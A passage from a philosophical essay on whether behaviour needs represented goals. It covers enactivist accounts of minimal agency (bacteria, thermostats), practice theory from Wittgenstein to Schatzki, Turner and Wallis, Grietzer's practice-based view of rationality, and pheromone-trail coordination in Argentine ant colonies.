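For simple systems, Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. Their definition of agency therefore still requires goals, but it doesn't require anything to represent them. An organism that does represent its goals can also satisfy the definition.

### A bacterium, a thermostat and a falling stone

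A bacterium meets all three conditions on their account. Its metabolism continually rebuilds the cell, including its membrane. It alters how much sugar it encounters by changing how often its flagella reverse their rotation. Its metabolism needs sugar, so the result can be better or worse for the bacterium itself. Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, adds that sucrose exists whether or not there are bacteria, but it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. Enactivists call this kind of relation to the environment sense-making.

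The bacterium detects changes in sugar concentration but not its own position, so the description of it as climbing a gradient comes from an observer. Even if its chemical trace of recent sugar levels counts as a representation, it represents only those levels, and nothing in the cell needs to represent staying alive. Staying alive is a goal for the bacterium because its parts would break down if it stopped regulating itself.

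A falling stone has no such goal. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes structures like rocks, which stay as they are if left alone, from those that last only while energy and matter flow through them. The stone doesn't have to do anything to remain a stone, and it doesn't adjust its fall. A tornado depends on a continual flow of energy, and its swirling pattern helps to sustain it. But it cannot do anything to survive when the temperature or pressure changes, so Barandiaran does not count it as an agent.

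A thermostat is a harder case because it switches the heating on and off, and so arguably modulates its coupling with the room. But it neither makes nor repairs its parts, which would last just as well if it were never used. A freezing room harms the householder but not the thermostat, so the goal of keeping the room at 65 degrees is the householder's.

Barandiaran and colleagues specify that the bacterium's swimming must depend on its metabolism. In the 1960s, however, the biochemist Julius Adler found that mutants of *E. coli* that could not metabolise galactose still swam towards it. Their receptors responded to the sugar whether or not the cell could use it. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about a reflex that helps an organism but operates independently of the rest of it, but they hold that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the agent's state acts on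 the agent as an external constraint. By that standard, some of the best-known bacterial swimming may not be fully the bacterium's own action.

Barandiaran and colleagues concluded that the robots of their day lacked even minimal agency. Such a robot counts as a unit because its parts are joined together and its designers find its performance useful. A system that only optimises a function fixed from outside has no norm of its own. Barandiaran still stresses that robots need people to design and maintain them. But the definition does not require agents to be alive, so it does not rule out artificial agents in principle. Di Paolo, Lawler and Vaccari (2023), in *Toward an Enactive Conception of Productive Practices*, think it conceivable that some artificial systems meet some or all of the conditions. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that the enactivist approach, unlike one based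 on intentions, can show that groups and human-machine systems are autonomous agents.

### Feedback, natural selection and drives

Besides self-maintenance, negative feedback could also explain goals without representations. Writers on cybernetics proposed this explanation in the 1940s. In negative feedback, a system corrects its departures from some state. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) examines the general account that the philosopher Ernest Nagel developed from this idea. Nagel thought a goal-directed process can reach its endpoint by different routes and keeps heading there despite disturbances. For example, the human body keeps the water content of blood at about 90%. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also reaches the same place from many starting points, so Nagel added a rather obscure condition to exclude it.

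Okasha thinks accounts of this kind have failed. A process can have a goal that it never reaches, or even one that does not exist. A salmon may head for the stream where it hatched after that stream has dried up, and a missing stream cannot provide feedback. Observed behaviour also does not settle which of several outcomes is the goal. Okasha concludes that if goal-directed processes have anything objective in common, it must lie inside the system, and that the most promising candidate is an inner representation of the goal. He also takes seriously the possibility that these processes have nothing in common. The explanation of how a salamander regrows a limb does not help explain how a salmon finds its stream, and people may group the two together only because both remind them of someone trying to do something.

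An enactivist can agree that we have to look inside the system, but point to its self-maintaining organisation rather than a representation. This works for the bacterium, but a need to survive does not explain why a salmon heads for one particular stream. Barandiaran and Rama discuss a similar case, a bird that migrates to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. They say that the destination still shapes the bird's flight because it is built into how the bird and its surroundings interact. If each landmark simply prompts the next stage of the journey, that interaction may be the whole explanation. But if the bird can correct its course after being blown somewhere unfamiliar, it becomes more plausible that it represents the destination.

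Natural selection is another source of goals. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that an evolved program, written mainly in DNA, guides goal-directed behaviour and encodes its goal. On this view the goal is encoded in the animal, though not in its mind. Okasha regards the program as at best a metaphor, because gene expression often depends on conditions in the environment. But selection can explain a behaviour's purpose even if there is no such program. Some plankton move up and down in the water each day in response to light, and the behaviour probably evolved because it helped their ancestors avoid predators. Nothing in the plankton has to register a predator. Okasha would call avoiding predators the function of this behaviour and constant light its goal, so a behaviour's function and goal can easily differ.

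Selection and self-maintenance also lead to different conclusions about particular cases. If chemists assembled a simple cell from scratch, it would have needs from the start, despite having no ancestors and so no history of selection. Pacific salmon die after they spawn. Selection easily explains why they spawn, because the salmon that did so left descendants, but self-maintenance does not, unless we say that the salmon is maintaining something other than itself.

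The philosopher Kim Sterelny's distinction between drives and desires helps to separate a need from a represented goal. A drive, such as thirst, responds to the condition of the body and pushes the animal into activity. A desire represents an outcome that the animal's behaviour then aims to bring about. Thirst can make an animal restless and more responsive to the sight of water until drinking ends the thirst. The animal will usually get a drink this way without any state that specifies drinking as the outcome.

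The hunger in Wallis's account of his lunch could be a drive of this kind. Drives are worse at explaining what people do when the relevant need is absent, such as buying tomorrow's food just after a large meal. Explaining that behaviour without desires requires another source for it, and habit is an obvious candidate.

### Habits that preserve themselves

Segundo-Ortin points out that if people had only biological goals, they would ignore everything irrelevant to survival and would never smoke or drink alcohol. He therefore turns to a later theory by Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran, which applies the idea of self-maintenance to patterns of perception and movement. Someone learning to cook has to keep the knife at the right distance from her fingers while watching or smelling the onion in the pan. She is clumsy at first, but with practice the patterns adjust to one another and form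 what Di Paolo and his colleagues call a sensorimotor scheme.

On this theory, a habit is a scheme that sustains itself but is precarious. Performing it strengthens the bodily and neural structures that support it, making it more likely to recur, and those structures weaken if the person stops. Habits also encourage or inhibit one another, forming a network somewhat like that of the reactions in a cell. The network has its own norm, which is to remain coherent, and it influences which affordances a person notices and takes up, even when several would serve her equally well. Enactivists add that habits can be flexible, so they do not regard habits as mechanical responses to a stimulus.

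Segundo-Ortin thinks enactivists have not explained how the right features of the environment reach the agent, and he borrows an answer from Gibson's ecological psychology. As a driver approaches an obstacle, its image expands in a way that specifies how soon she will hit it. She can learn to brake in response to this pattern without calculating her speed and distance. Her habits explain why she uses the pattern, which allows them to guide her braking at the right moment.

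The comparison with a cell is weaker than it first appears. A path across a lawn also becomes clearer the more people walk on it, and grass covers it if they stop, but the path does not have the goal of surviving. The bacterium was a plausible agent because it regulated its surroundings in ways that kept it going. Defenders of self-sustaining habits therefore need to show that people adjust their behaviour to protect the network of habits, and Segundo-Ortin accepts that the theory still needs development and testing. Barandiaran and Rama concede part of the point when they say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. In their view, a single habit has norms only in a basic sense, and only a complex web of habits can have them in the proper sense.

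### One goal or many?

Barandiaran and Rama make the maintenance of this web the agent's highest goal and arrange other goals beneath it as means. They imagine a party guest who wants ginger ale in his favourite kind of glass. He needs both the drink and the glass, but he can get each in several ways. He looks for ginger ale in the refrigerator and the pantry, tries a shop, and finds some at a café. If the café had had none either, he might have settled for another drink that helped him feel at ease. What he does when one option fails is good evidence of what he wanted.

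This structure also helps distinguish goals from states that a system merely settles into. For Barandiaran and Rama, a goal must help start the behaviour, and the agent must compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. The behaviour must also end appropriately, so that an agent who fails will persist, try something else or give up. If a goal were simply whatever state a system settles into, no behaviour could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Death does not meet Barandiaran and Rama's requirements, because organisms work against the things that bring it closer.

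A single highest goal doesn't determine the lower ones. A guest's web of habits could stay coherent whether he drinks ginger ale or tea, and only his history explains why he wants ginger ale. A person also contains several organisations that maintain themselves; Barandiaran and colleagues mention metabolic, immune, neural and social ones. Self-maintenance therefore seems to fix many goals, which can conflict. An enactivist can use such conflicts to explain smoking as behaviour that sustains part of a person's web of habits while damaging the body those habits depend on.

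That explanation is plausible for smoking, but almost any repeated behaviour sustains some pattern, so the theory needs independent evidence of which pattern the person is maintaining. It also has difficulty explaining harmful acts that are not habitual. Suppose a woman runs into a burning house to rescue a stranger, something she has never done before. An enactivist could say that she is preserving her identity as a brave person. The ordinary explanation, that she wanted to save him and believed he was inside, also predicts that she will turn back if she learns he is already out.

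### What anticipation requires

The rescuer responds to something that has not happened yet, and simpler organisms may do so too. According to Segundo-Ortin, Di Paolo noticed that the original enactivist theory could not explain why an animal's footprint matters to a predator. The footprint has no direct effect on the predator's metabolism, although following it may lead to food. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to monitor changes and respond to where they are heading before they become dangerous. Adaptivity would let a predator treat the footprint as an opportunity, but the theory would still need to explain how an organism comes to have this capacity.

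In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object that enactivists do not always specify what internal organisation is needed for anticipatory action. They also call Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 account too permissive, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can be as stable as a cell. The first objection is harder to answer than the second, which is unfair because the 2009 account requires the norm to come from the system's own organisation and so excludes the thermostat.

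López-Díaz and Gershenson propose that a system can be goal-directed without being an agent. It becomes an agent only when its own organisation lets it adjust how it interacts with its environment in light of possible futures. They add time to a mathematical model in which an organism makes its components and assembles them into working parts. The parts that constrain an organism's processes act, decay and regenerate at different rates. In their view, a self-producing organisation that runs on these different timescales already has a primitive form of anticipation.

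López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that living things contain symbols that help to build the machinery that interprets them, much as genes specify the proteins that read genes. Their position, which they call "computationally enactivist", would give enactivists some of the detail they lack, though perhaps not in a form that all of them want. On this view, a bacterium could have goals that it does not represent but still need symbols to have any goals.

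### Having a purpose and acting for a reason

Barandiaran writes that a cell swimming towards nutrients has compelling "reasons" to do so, because it needs to eat. He puts the word in quotation marks, and he also says that bacteria are a long way from genuine intentions. The bacterium's need explains why swimming towards sugar is good for it. But when Anscombe asks "Why?", she is asking for the agent's own reason, and the bacterium does not treat its need as a reason to do anything.

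Barandiaran and Rama likewise hold that behaviour can be purposeful without being intentional. Their example is Jean Piaget's experiment in which an infant repeatedly finds a toy at place A, then watches someone hide it at place B and still searches at A. The search is goal-directed, because infants change course if the box at A moves while they are crawling towards it. After a failed search they look more at the people around them, which suggests they expected to find the toy. But they cannot yet manage the conflicting pulls of A and B. For Barandiaran and Rama, intentional agency requires the ability to reshape such pulls by committing to one goal or giving it priority over another.

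They explain the mistake by saying that a memory of earlier movements towards A overrides a short-term memory of the toy at B. A defender of representations will reply that a short-term memory of a hidden toy represents where the toy is. Barandiaran and Rama can describe the memory as one more influence on the infant's movements, but they would then have to explain how it is about that toy in that place.

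The same difficulty arises for adults. Barandiaran and Rama argue that when a hungry man walks to the fridge for a snack, his goal lies in a tension that shapes the whole walk, and no separate state has to represent the snack. On their view, he acts intentionally if he can put the snack off because he has decided to finish his work first. They do not explain how he could commit to finishing the work without representing it in some way.

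## What does it mean to explain behaviour by a practice?

Practice theorists in sociology and philosophy explain behaviour partly by the patterns people share. In many offices, for example, everyone eats at about the same time and colleagues notice who leaves early. This may be part of why a man finishes his work before having a snack. Practice theorists disagree about how much of his behaviour is left for his own aims to explain.

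### From rules to practices

Much of practice theory goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. In one example, a pupil learns to write out a number series by adding two each time. After 1,000 he writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher could give him a further rule for interpreting "add two", but the pupil could misapply that one as well. If people always needed an interpretation to follow a rule, they would need another to follow the interpretation, and nobody could get started. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule "which is not an interpretation", and that people show they have it by what they do in actual cases.

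Rouse (2007), in *Practice Theory*, explains that many theorists use "practice" to name the background competence that makes rule-following possible. These theorists study what people do in public, as the mid-twentieth-century behaviourists did, but they describe it as greeting, bidding or promising, rather than as movements of the limbs as most behaviourists did. Wittgenstein's argument gives reason to doubt that all competence can be explained by rules that people interpret, but it leaves open whether the background competence depends on internal representations of some other kind.

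The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu located this background in the habitus, a set of lasting dispositions that people acquire from the conditions they grow up in and carry from one situation to another. People of the same social class will then act in similar ways without having agreed to do so or consulted a norm. Bourdieu described the habitus as "spontaneity without consciousness or will". Rouse warns that such accounts can easily equivocate. A theorist may explain how people acquire their dispositions by repetition and conditioning alone, and then credit those dispositions with behaviour far more flexible and expressive than conditioning would produce.

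Reckwitz, in *Toward a Theory of Social Practices* (2002), drew on Bourdieu and others to present practice theory as a distinct approach. He contrasted it with theories that locate social life in people's minds, in texts or in interactions between people. Most practice theorists still leave some role for what individuals want.

### The ends that belong to a practice

In *Practices and People* (Schatzki, 2017), the philosopher Theodore Schatzki describes four things that make many people's actions parts of one practice. The first is practical understandings, which are knowing what to do with one's body to carry out an action, such as moving an arm back and forth to wave. The second is rules, by which he means explicit instructions. The third is general understandings, such as a sense of the nobility of teaching. The fourth is what he calls the practice's teleoaffective structure, which is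 the ends, projects, tasks and emotions that the practice requires or treats as acceptable.

Checking homework involves all of these. A parent needs to know how to ask a question without giving away the answer. She may have a rule that homework comes before television, and she probably shares a general sense that education matters. Other people will expect her to be trying to help the child learn, and to be reasonably patient.

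Alkemeyer (2025), in *The Subjects of Practices*, describes a handball goalkeeper who throws himself towards a ball that an untrained person would dodge. The practice has directed his physical, emotional and mental abilities towards blocking the ball. It would be odd to say he has no goal, even if he has no time to think about it. The sociologist and philosopher Stephen Turner likewise observes, in *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, 2025), that practices as Bourdieu and Reckwitz conceive them usually have a goal, whether or not anyone makes it explicit.

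An end that belongs to a practice need not be the participant's own. A father may check homework only to impress his daughter's teacher. Schatzki allows for this because he places each action both in a practice and in a particular person's life, and denies that either can be reduced to the other. The practice explains why there is such a thing as checking homework and what counts as doing it acceptably, but we also need to know about this father to explain why he is doing it tonight.

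Schatzki nonetheless disagrees with Davidson about causes. Turner reports in *Practice Then and Now* (2007) that, for Schatzki, the actions that compose a practice express its understandings, rules and ends but are not caused by them. This is closer to Anscombe's view that a person's purpose is part of the correct description of what she is doing. A practice theorist can therefore reject the causal theory of action and still accept that people act for ends.

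Stronger versions of practice theory give people a smaller role. They treat practices as units that "recruit" people as carriers and shape how they act, think and feel. Alkemeyer objects that this obscures the effort people put into starting a practice, keeping it going and coping when something unexpected happens. People also differ in how committed they are and in the interests they try to advance. He therefore wants to restore motives and reflection to practice theory, while accepting that practices help form them.

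### Wallis's ecology of practices

Wallis defends one of the strong versions. He describes society as an "ecology of practices", in which each practice relies on others and people fill the roles. The practices are what survive, and they need not be good for the people who carry them out, war being an example. He even applies the idea to an ant colony defending its nest.

Wallis completes his account of lunch by appealing to the ecology. The fridge and the gnocchi could guide him to a meal only because people had made them and put them where he would find them. One objection is that even if he needed no more intelligence than an insect to eat lunch, somebody must have thought hard to create such a convenient kitchen. Wallis answers that nobody designed the whole arrangement. New practices develop out of old ones, and evolutionary pressures select among them, as they did in producing the eye.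 For example, a committee might have set up the stock market, but trade, money and committees already existed.

The account also covers some behaviour that looks like planning. Wallis sees gnocchi on the shelf, buys it and puts it in the fridge, usually without planning to eat it at, say, one o'clock next Wednesday. A few days later, the packet prompts him to cook. His weekly shop provides for future hunger without his having to think about any particular meal. This helps to explain how someone could buy tomorrow's food just after a large lunch, without hunger to motivate them.

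However, selection is better at explaining why a society has weekly shopping than why a particular man goes to the supermarket on a particular day. The practice may have survived because it keeps people fed, while he goes because it is Saturday. We could test whether next week's meals influence him by seeing if he still fills his trolley the day before leaving on holiday. If he buys less, he is responding to a week that has not happened yet. A suitcase in the hall might prompt him to buy less, but he would still have to connect it with how much food he will need.

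Wallis allows that people sometimes reason with symbols, so his view is less extreme than the claim that all human behaviour happens without representations. He might reason this way himself when deciding whether he can afford a bottle of whisky. He also believes that Antoni Gaudí must have thought about the Sagrada Família, the church he designed in Barcelona, but in terms that the practices of masons, engineers and priests had already supplied.

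### The hungry child and the geography homework

Wallis develops the mechanism through a real conversation that William Mann published in 1988. A child tells his mother that he is hungry, and she asks whether he did a good job of his geography homework. He says that he did and asks what there is to eat. She asks to read the homework and then asks for the capital of Brazil. He says Rio de Janeiro, she tells him to think about it, and he corrects himself to Brasilia. When he asks whether he can eat now, she says he can have something later and asks for the capital of Venezuela. He gets it right and asks again what he can eat, and she offers him cereal.

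English speakers follow this easily, although the mother says nothing about food until the child has raised it three times. AI researchers traditionally tried to explain such conversations by having a program work out what each speaker believes, wants and intends. Wallis proposes that people instead learn which actions lead to which opportunities, and build up a stock of familiar sequences with a beginning, a middle and an end. A person who recognises the beginning can predict the end that will follow if the middle takes place. If he can supply the middle and "somehow wants the outcome", he can act in a way that looks rational without representing anything in symbols.

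The child says "I'm hungry" because saying it has often led to food. His mother's reply fits the practice of checking homework rather than that of getting something to eat, so he now has to decide whether to keep asking for food or switch practices. According to Wallis, "purposive human action" occurs at this point. The child chooses between practices without deliberating about which words to use. He takes into account factors such as his mother's power over him, and he predicts what each choice will bring by remembering how similar episodes ended. When she says he can eat later, he knows what will happen if he keeps pestering her. When she stops asking questions, he tries asking for food again.

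This account makes it plausible that the child can hold the conversation without thinking about his mother's mind. He doesn't need to know why she cares about geography, just as a sheepdog doesn't need a theory of what sheep think. Wallis adds that when someone walks up to a cash machine with a card in her hand, we can see what she is about to do. But an unfamiliar case would be a better test. Suppose the mother refuses him food because she wrongly thinks he has just had lunch at a friend's house. If he has never been in this situation before and immediately tells her that the lunch was cancelled, the easiest explanation is that he has grasped what she believes.

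The account does less to remove the child's own beliefs and desires from the explanation. He wants to eat, and he expects that answering the questions will get him food sooner than arguing would. A causal theorist can accept almost everything Wallis says about familiar sequences and reply that a desire and a belief still explain which sequence the child continues. Wallis can answer that a prediction need not be a sentence in the head, but many representations are not sentences either. The child's memory of how such episodes end helps him act now because it carries information about a meal that is not yet on the table, and people usually posit a representation to explain that kind of guidance.

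Wallis suggests that large language models also work with practices. People mostly write about practices, he argues, so what a model learns about cats is that we pat them and that they knock things off window sills. On his account, a model prompted with "I'm hungry" selects the practice of a mother feeding a child and rewrites it to suit the rest of the prompt, without reasoning from cereal to food to hunger. He offers this as a hypothesis, without an experiment. A sensible reply about cereal would not test it, because a model that did reason through those steps could give the same reply. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found some evidence of intermediate steps inside one of the company's models. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern of activity associated with Texas helped produce the answer, Austin. When they replaced that pattern with the one for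 California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. Such models may therefore rewrite familiar material, but that is unlikely to be all they do.

### Practices with standards of their own

Peli Grietzer's 2026 essay in The Gradient, *After Orthogonality*, also replaces goals with practices, but keeps much more of the agent's reasoning. Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals and that AI systems shouldn't have them either. In Grietzer's account, people act rationally by aligning their actions to practices, which consist of actions, dispositions to act, resources and criteria for evaluating what people do. Wallis's child needs only to know how a practice usually goes, whereas Grietzer thinks a participant must also care whether she is doing it well.

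The main example is mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that good mathematics, besides being elegant or rigorous, tends to lead to more good mathematics. Grietzer uses this idea to define a eudaimonic practice, named after the Greek word for flourishing. In such a practice, actions that score highly by the practice's own criteria reliably help to bring about more high-scoring actions, with possible exceptions. A rational participant tries to raise the total score, but only through actions that themselves score well. The essay's slogan for this is "promote x x-ingly". For example, an honest person promotes honesty by honest means.

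Grietzer supports the view with a dilemma about activities such as friendship. If two friends talked openly only because it was rational in itself, their conversation would be a kind of ritual, but friends also talk to become closer. If their talk were merely a means to some further good, it would be hard to say what that good was, since talking openly is much of what makes friendship worth having. Grietzer concludes that the friends aim to participate excellently in something open-ended.

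Grietzer's view rules out a final goal that lies outside the practice and justifies everything done within it, but it still allows goals in the ordinary sense. In the essay's examples, novelists revise chapters to improve their manuscripts and gymnasts practise flips to get better at them. A novelist revising a chapter represents an outcome (a better manuscript), and that representation guides what she changes. Grietzer's view is therefore poor support for the claim that practice-based behaviour needs no represented goals.

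The definition is also too broad. A family feud can meet it, since each act of revenge that the family admires provokes the other side, creating an occasion for another. Grietzer treats moral virtues such as kindness as practices that apply in every part of life, and could therefore say that a feud fails by the standards of kindness. But then a practice's success in sustaining itself does not show that taking part in it is rational. We also need a reason to let kindness override the feud's standards.

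### Can many people have the same practice?

Even if one practice explains what both the mother and the child do, they may not each have a copy of it. Turner (1994), in *The Social Theory of Practices*, questions whether people share practices in this sense. As he restates the argument in *Practice Then and Now*, sharing a practice or an unspoken assumption means having the same one, but learners can learn only from other people's observable behaviour. Even explicit communication often goes wrong, and passing on exactly the same unspoken thing would require a much more reliable channel. Training can make performances look alike, but that doesn't show that the same thing produces them.

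Turner thinks each person instead acquires her own habits in her own way. Rituals and feedback keep people's outward behaviour similar. For example, people who pray together may make the same movements while the prayer affects each of them differently.

Turner also considers whether mirror neurons, a later discovery in neuroscience, provide the missing channel. These brain cells fire both when an animal makes a movement and when it sees another make it. They might help to explain why French women began to walk like the Americans they saw in films, without any training, as the anthropologist Marcel Mauss noticed after the First World War. But Turner points out that mirroring copies only what people can see or hear, and that the result depends on who is watching. Dancers mirror a dance differently from people who can't dance, and millions have watched Tiger Woods swing a golf club without acquiring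 his swing.

Schatzki replies that a practice requires people's actions to fit together, which doesn't require complete sharing. This suits the homework case well, because the mother needs the ability to test a child and the child needs a different ability, to answer. Andrew Pickering, who studies scientific practice, finds the continuity in the objects that people use. Turner illustrates the point with American Indians who became skilled riders once they had horses, perhaps with little help from European traditions of horsemanship. In the 2025 interview with Shove and colleagues, Turner gives shared public objects more weight than he used to. Gulick (1998), in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice*, objects that Turner's original alternative is needlessly atomistic because it explains everything by individual habits.

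Wallis says that people imitate one another's practices at a shallow level. For his purposes, it is enough that each can predict what the other will do next, so he does not need them to have identical inner copies. Turner's argument is a bigger problem for the claim that practices survive while people merely carry them out. If each person has only her own habits, then what survives is a resemblance between performances. Those habits help to sustain it, as do fridges, schools and supermarkets. The resemblance helps explain why the mother's question is familiar, but it cannot by itself move the child to answer. To explain his answer, we still need to know what he has learned and what he wants.

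### Conforming to a practice and following it

A person's behaviour can fit the pattern of a practice even though she is not following the practice. Suppose a tourist at an auction raises her hand to wave to a friend. Bidders raise their hands too, but she is not bidding. In Anscombe's terms, her action is intentional under the description "waving" but not under the description "bidding".

We cannot capture this difference by finding a regularity in what people do. Rouse draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's point that any finite set of performances fits indefinitely many patterns. Suppose the child has answered twenty geography questions correctly. He may have been naming the capital each time, or naming the city his mother wanted to hear. His answers so far fit both descriptions, which require different answers only when his mother gets a capital wrong. We cannot work out from the regularity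 which answer would then be the correct way to go on.

Rouse proposes that performances belong to one practice because people can properly hold each of them to account as correct or incorrect. When the child says Rio de Janeiro, his mother treats it as a mistake and tells him to think about it. Her correction could be mistaken too, and someone else could then correct her. A parent may tell a child "We don't hit other children, do we?" because the child has just hit one. This would be false as a description of what the child does, but the parent says it to hold him to a norm. The participants may even disagree about what the norm is. Rouse cites Alasdair MacIntyre's remark that the tradition of Judaism includes a continuous argument over what it means to be a Jew.

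Turner doubts that this explains anything. He thinks it may commit Rouse to a realm of norms separate from cause and effect, and he questions whether there are any facts about such norms to explain. Even so, most people will recognise a difference between a child who says "Brasilia" because it is the capital and one who says it because it will end the questions. Wallis can explain the second child's answer by what the child expects his mother to do. To explain the first child's answer, Wallis would need to give the child some sensitivity to whether an answer is right, as well as to what it leads to.

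Both children still answer on purpose. The one who cares only about cereal uses the practice of checking homework to get it, and he could give a good answer to Anscombe's question "Why?". So acting intentionally within a practice does not require accepting its standards, though it does require more than matching its pattern by accident, as the tourist does.

### The circularity problem

Neo-pragmatist philosophers hold that individual intelligence derives from norm-governed social practices, not the other way round. In *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, Heras-Escribano (2025) describes a problem for this view. To join a practice, a child seems to need some grasp of what other people are doing and what they expect. If that kind of understanding comes only from taking part in practices, she can't have it before she joins.

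The difficulty arises in explaining how babies learn to talk. On the account Rouse describes, babies begin by imitating sounds, and adults respond as though the sounds already meant something. But the baby also has to pick up what words mean, since even a parrot can repeat them. Rouse says that the adults' cues must prompt the right responses "rather than merely causally provoking" them. That seems correct, but a baby who can respond in this way already has some of the understanding the account was supposed to explain.

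Radical enactivists try to escape the circle by distinguishing directedness from content. As Heras-Escribano describes their answer, biological functions provide mechanisms for recognising other people and conforming to what they do. An infant can use these mechanisms to join in the practices that will later give her thoughts content.

Critics reply that this view faces a dilemma. The radical enactivists Hutto and Myin deny that evolution can give a frog's state a content such as "fly". If social practices can produce content by natural means, their opponents will ask why biological functions can't do the same. If social practices can't produce it either, radical enactivists have not explained where content comes from. *Continuity Skepticism in Doubt* argues that such a dilemma is not fatal to radical enactivism, and maintains that only minds that have mastered special sociocultural practices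 have content. Social practices do differ from evolution in at least one relevant way. When a child points at a pellet and says "fly", someone can tell her that it isn't a fly and show her one. This correction distinguishes flies from other small dark things, which the frog's evolutionary history arguably does not do.

But someone who corrects a child in this way already has thoughts with content, so the example does not explain how the first such practices began. Heras-Escribano complains that radical enactivists do not describe their mechanisms of social recognition in detail, and that the move from directedness to content is "simply assumed, not explained". He proposes to explain it by combining Gibson's ecological psychology with a non-descriptive account of social norms. On such an account, telling a child that she is holding her spoon wrongly guides what she does rather than reporting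 a further fact about her or the spoon. This would help with the circularity if a child could respond to such guidance without first representing the norm. An earlier paper, *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno, 2024), also uses ecological psychology to explain how directedness itself arises.

*Not thinking about the same thing. Enactivism, pragmatism and intentionality* (2025) argues that the pragmatist tradition gives reasons against the enactivist view that intentionality is a basic feature of cognition. If so, infants would need even less to join in social practices, but we would have to explain more by appeal to those practices.

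An infant who stops banging a cup when her father frowns need not have any thought about rules. A few years later, she may tell her brother off for banging his, or feel that she did something wrong when nobody was looking. To avoid circularity, a theory has to explain how she gets from the first stage to the second in steps that never require the understanding they are supposed to produce. The child in Wallis's example has already taken those steps. He can talk, so even radical enactivists can credit him with beliefs about cereal and Brasilia, and the circularity problem is no reason to deny that he answered his mother intentionally.

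## Does an ant colony pursue goals?

The child in Wallis's example can tell his mother what he wants, but Wallis also finds practices among creatures that can't talk. He writes that social insects lay down their lives because they are "wired that way", not out of love for their fellow insects. He assumes that a single ant doesn't have a strategy or even a practice. The ant society does have practices, such as attacking intruders, which it does by producing ants that act as soldiers. Wallis thinks it would be a mistake to credit the nest with a strategy for protecting itself, because that would suggest that it has goals and representations of an enemy, war and casualties.

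This argument conflates goals with representations. A colony that repels intruders and replaces the soldiers it loses tends towards safety, even if nothing in it represents safety. So the colony could have a goal without representing it, and showing that it represents no enemy would not show that it has no goals.

Wallis is probably right about the enemy. Ants recognise their nestmates by the smell of waxy chemicals on their bodies. In 2000 Dangsheng Liang and Jules Silverman reported that Argentine ants attacked former nestmates that had eaten cockroaches, because chemicals from the cockroaches had changed the nestmates' smell. An ant can attack whatever smells wrong without registering that it comes from another colony. A defender of content might point to the alarm pheromone, a chemical that ants release when disturbed. Dhein explains in *How Ants Can Help Solve the Mystery of Intentionality*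 that, on Millikan's teleosemantics, the pheromone means something like "Danger!" because of the defensive behaviour it was selected to trigger. Even if that is right, a signal of present danger has much less content than a strategy.

Wallis also mentions people who compare termite mounds to cathedrals and infer that a termite colony must contain a "distributed representation" that lets it make rational decisions. He suggests instead seeing the Sagrada Família as an example of "insect intelligence" in humans. Whether this comparison is fair depends on how insect colonies coordinate their work.

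### Stigmergy and the double bridge

In the mid-twentieth century, the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé watched termites build nests. They began by dropping pellets of earth here and there, without coordination. Once the pellets in one place became dense enough, they stimulated other termites to add more, and pillars and arches formed. Grassé called this stigmergy, which is coordination through traces that animals leave in their surroundings. A termite doesn't need to know what the others are doing, because it responds to the results of their work.

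Many ants coordinate in a similar way, by laying pheromone as they walk and tending to follow paths where it is stronger. Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, studied how such trails form. In the best-known experiment from this research, a bridge with two equally long branches joined a nest of Argentine ants to the area beyond it. The ants used both branches at first, but after some minutes most were using the same one. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, report that over many repetitions the ants settled on each branch about half the time, so nothing about the branches explains the choice. A few more ants happened to take one branch early on, and the extra pheromone they left there attracted others.

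Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella (1999), in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, give the rule that researchers fitted to these results. The probability that the next ant takes branch A is:

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

Here A and B are the numbers of ants that have already crossed each branch. They stand in for the amounts of pheromone, assuming that little evaporates during an experiment of about an hour. The number k determines how many ants must cross before the trail makes much difference, and n determines how strongly ants favour the more heavily marked branch. Simulations matched the behaviour of real ants when k was about 20 and n about 2.

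Suppose 20 ants have crossed branch A and 10 have crossed branch B. The next ant takes A with probability 40² / (40² + 30²), or 64%. This is slightly below A's 67% share of the traffic so far, so the early lead can still shrink. But once 80 ants have crossed A and 20 have crossed B, the probability is 100² / (100² + 40²), or about 86%. That is above A's 80% share, so A will tend to pull further ahead. If n were 1 and k were still 20, A would not tend to pull further ahead, and about 95% of colonies would end up with between 35% and 65% of their traffic on each branch.

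In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) gave colonies a short and a long branch to food, and the colonies usually settled on the short one. Ants that happen to take the short branch reach the food first. When they start back, that branch has more pheromone at the food end, so they tend to return the same way and mark it again. The colony can therefore settle on the shorter branch without any ant comparing the two lengths.

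Experimenters also tried offering only the long branch for half an hour before adding the short one. Most of the ants kept to the long branch because it already had a strong trail. If the colony had the goal of finding the shortest route, this was a poor way to pursue it. Some other ants adjust better because they lay two pheromones, a long-lasting one while exploring and a shorter-lasting one that strongly recruits other ants to food. Their trails to exhausted food fade quickly, while the exploratory trails make it easier to exploit new food. This makes the colony more flexible without any ant having a wider view of the situation.

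### What a single ant does on a trail

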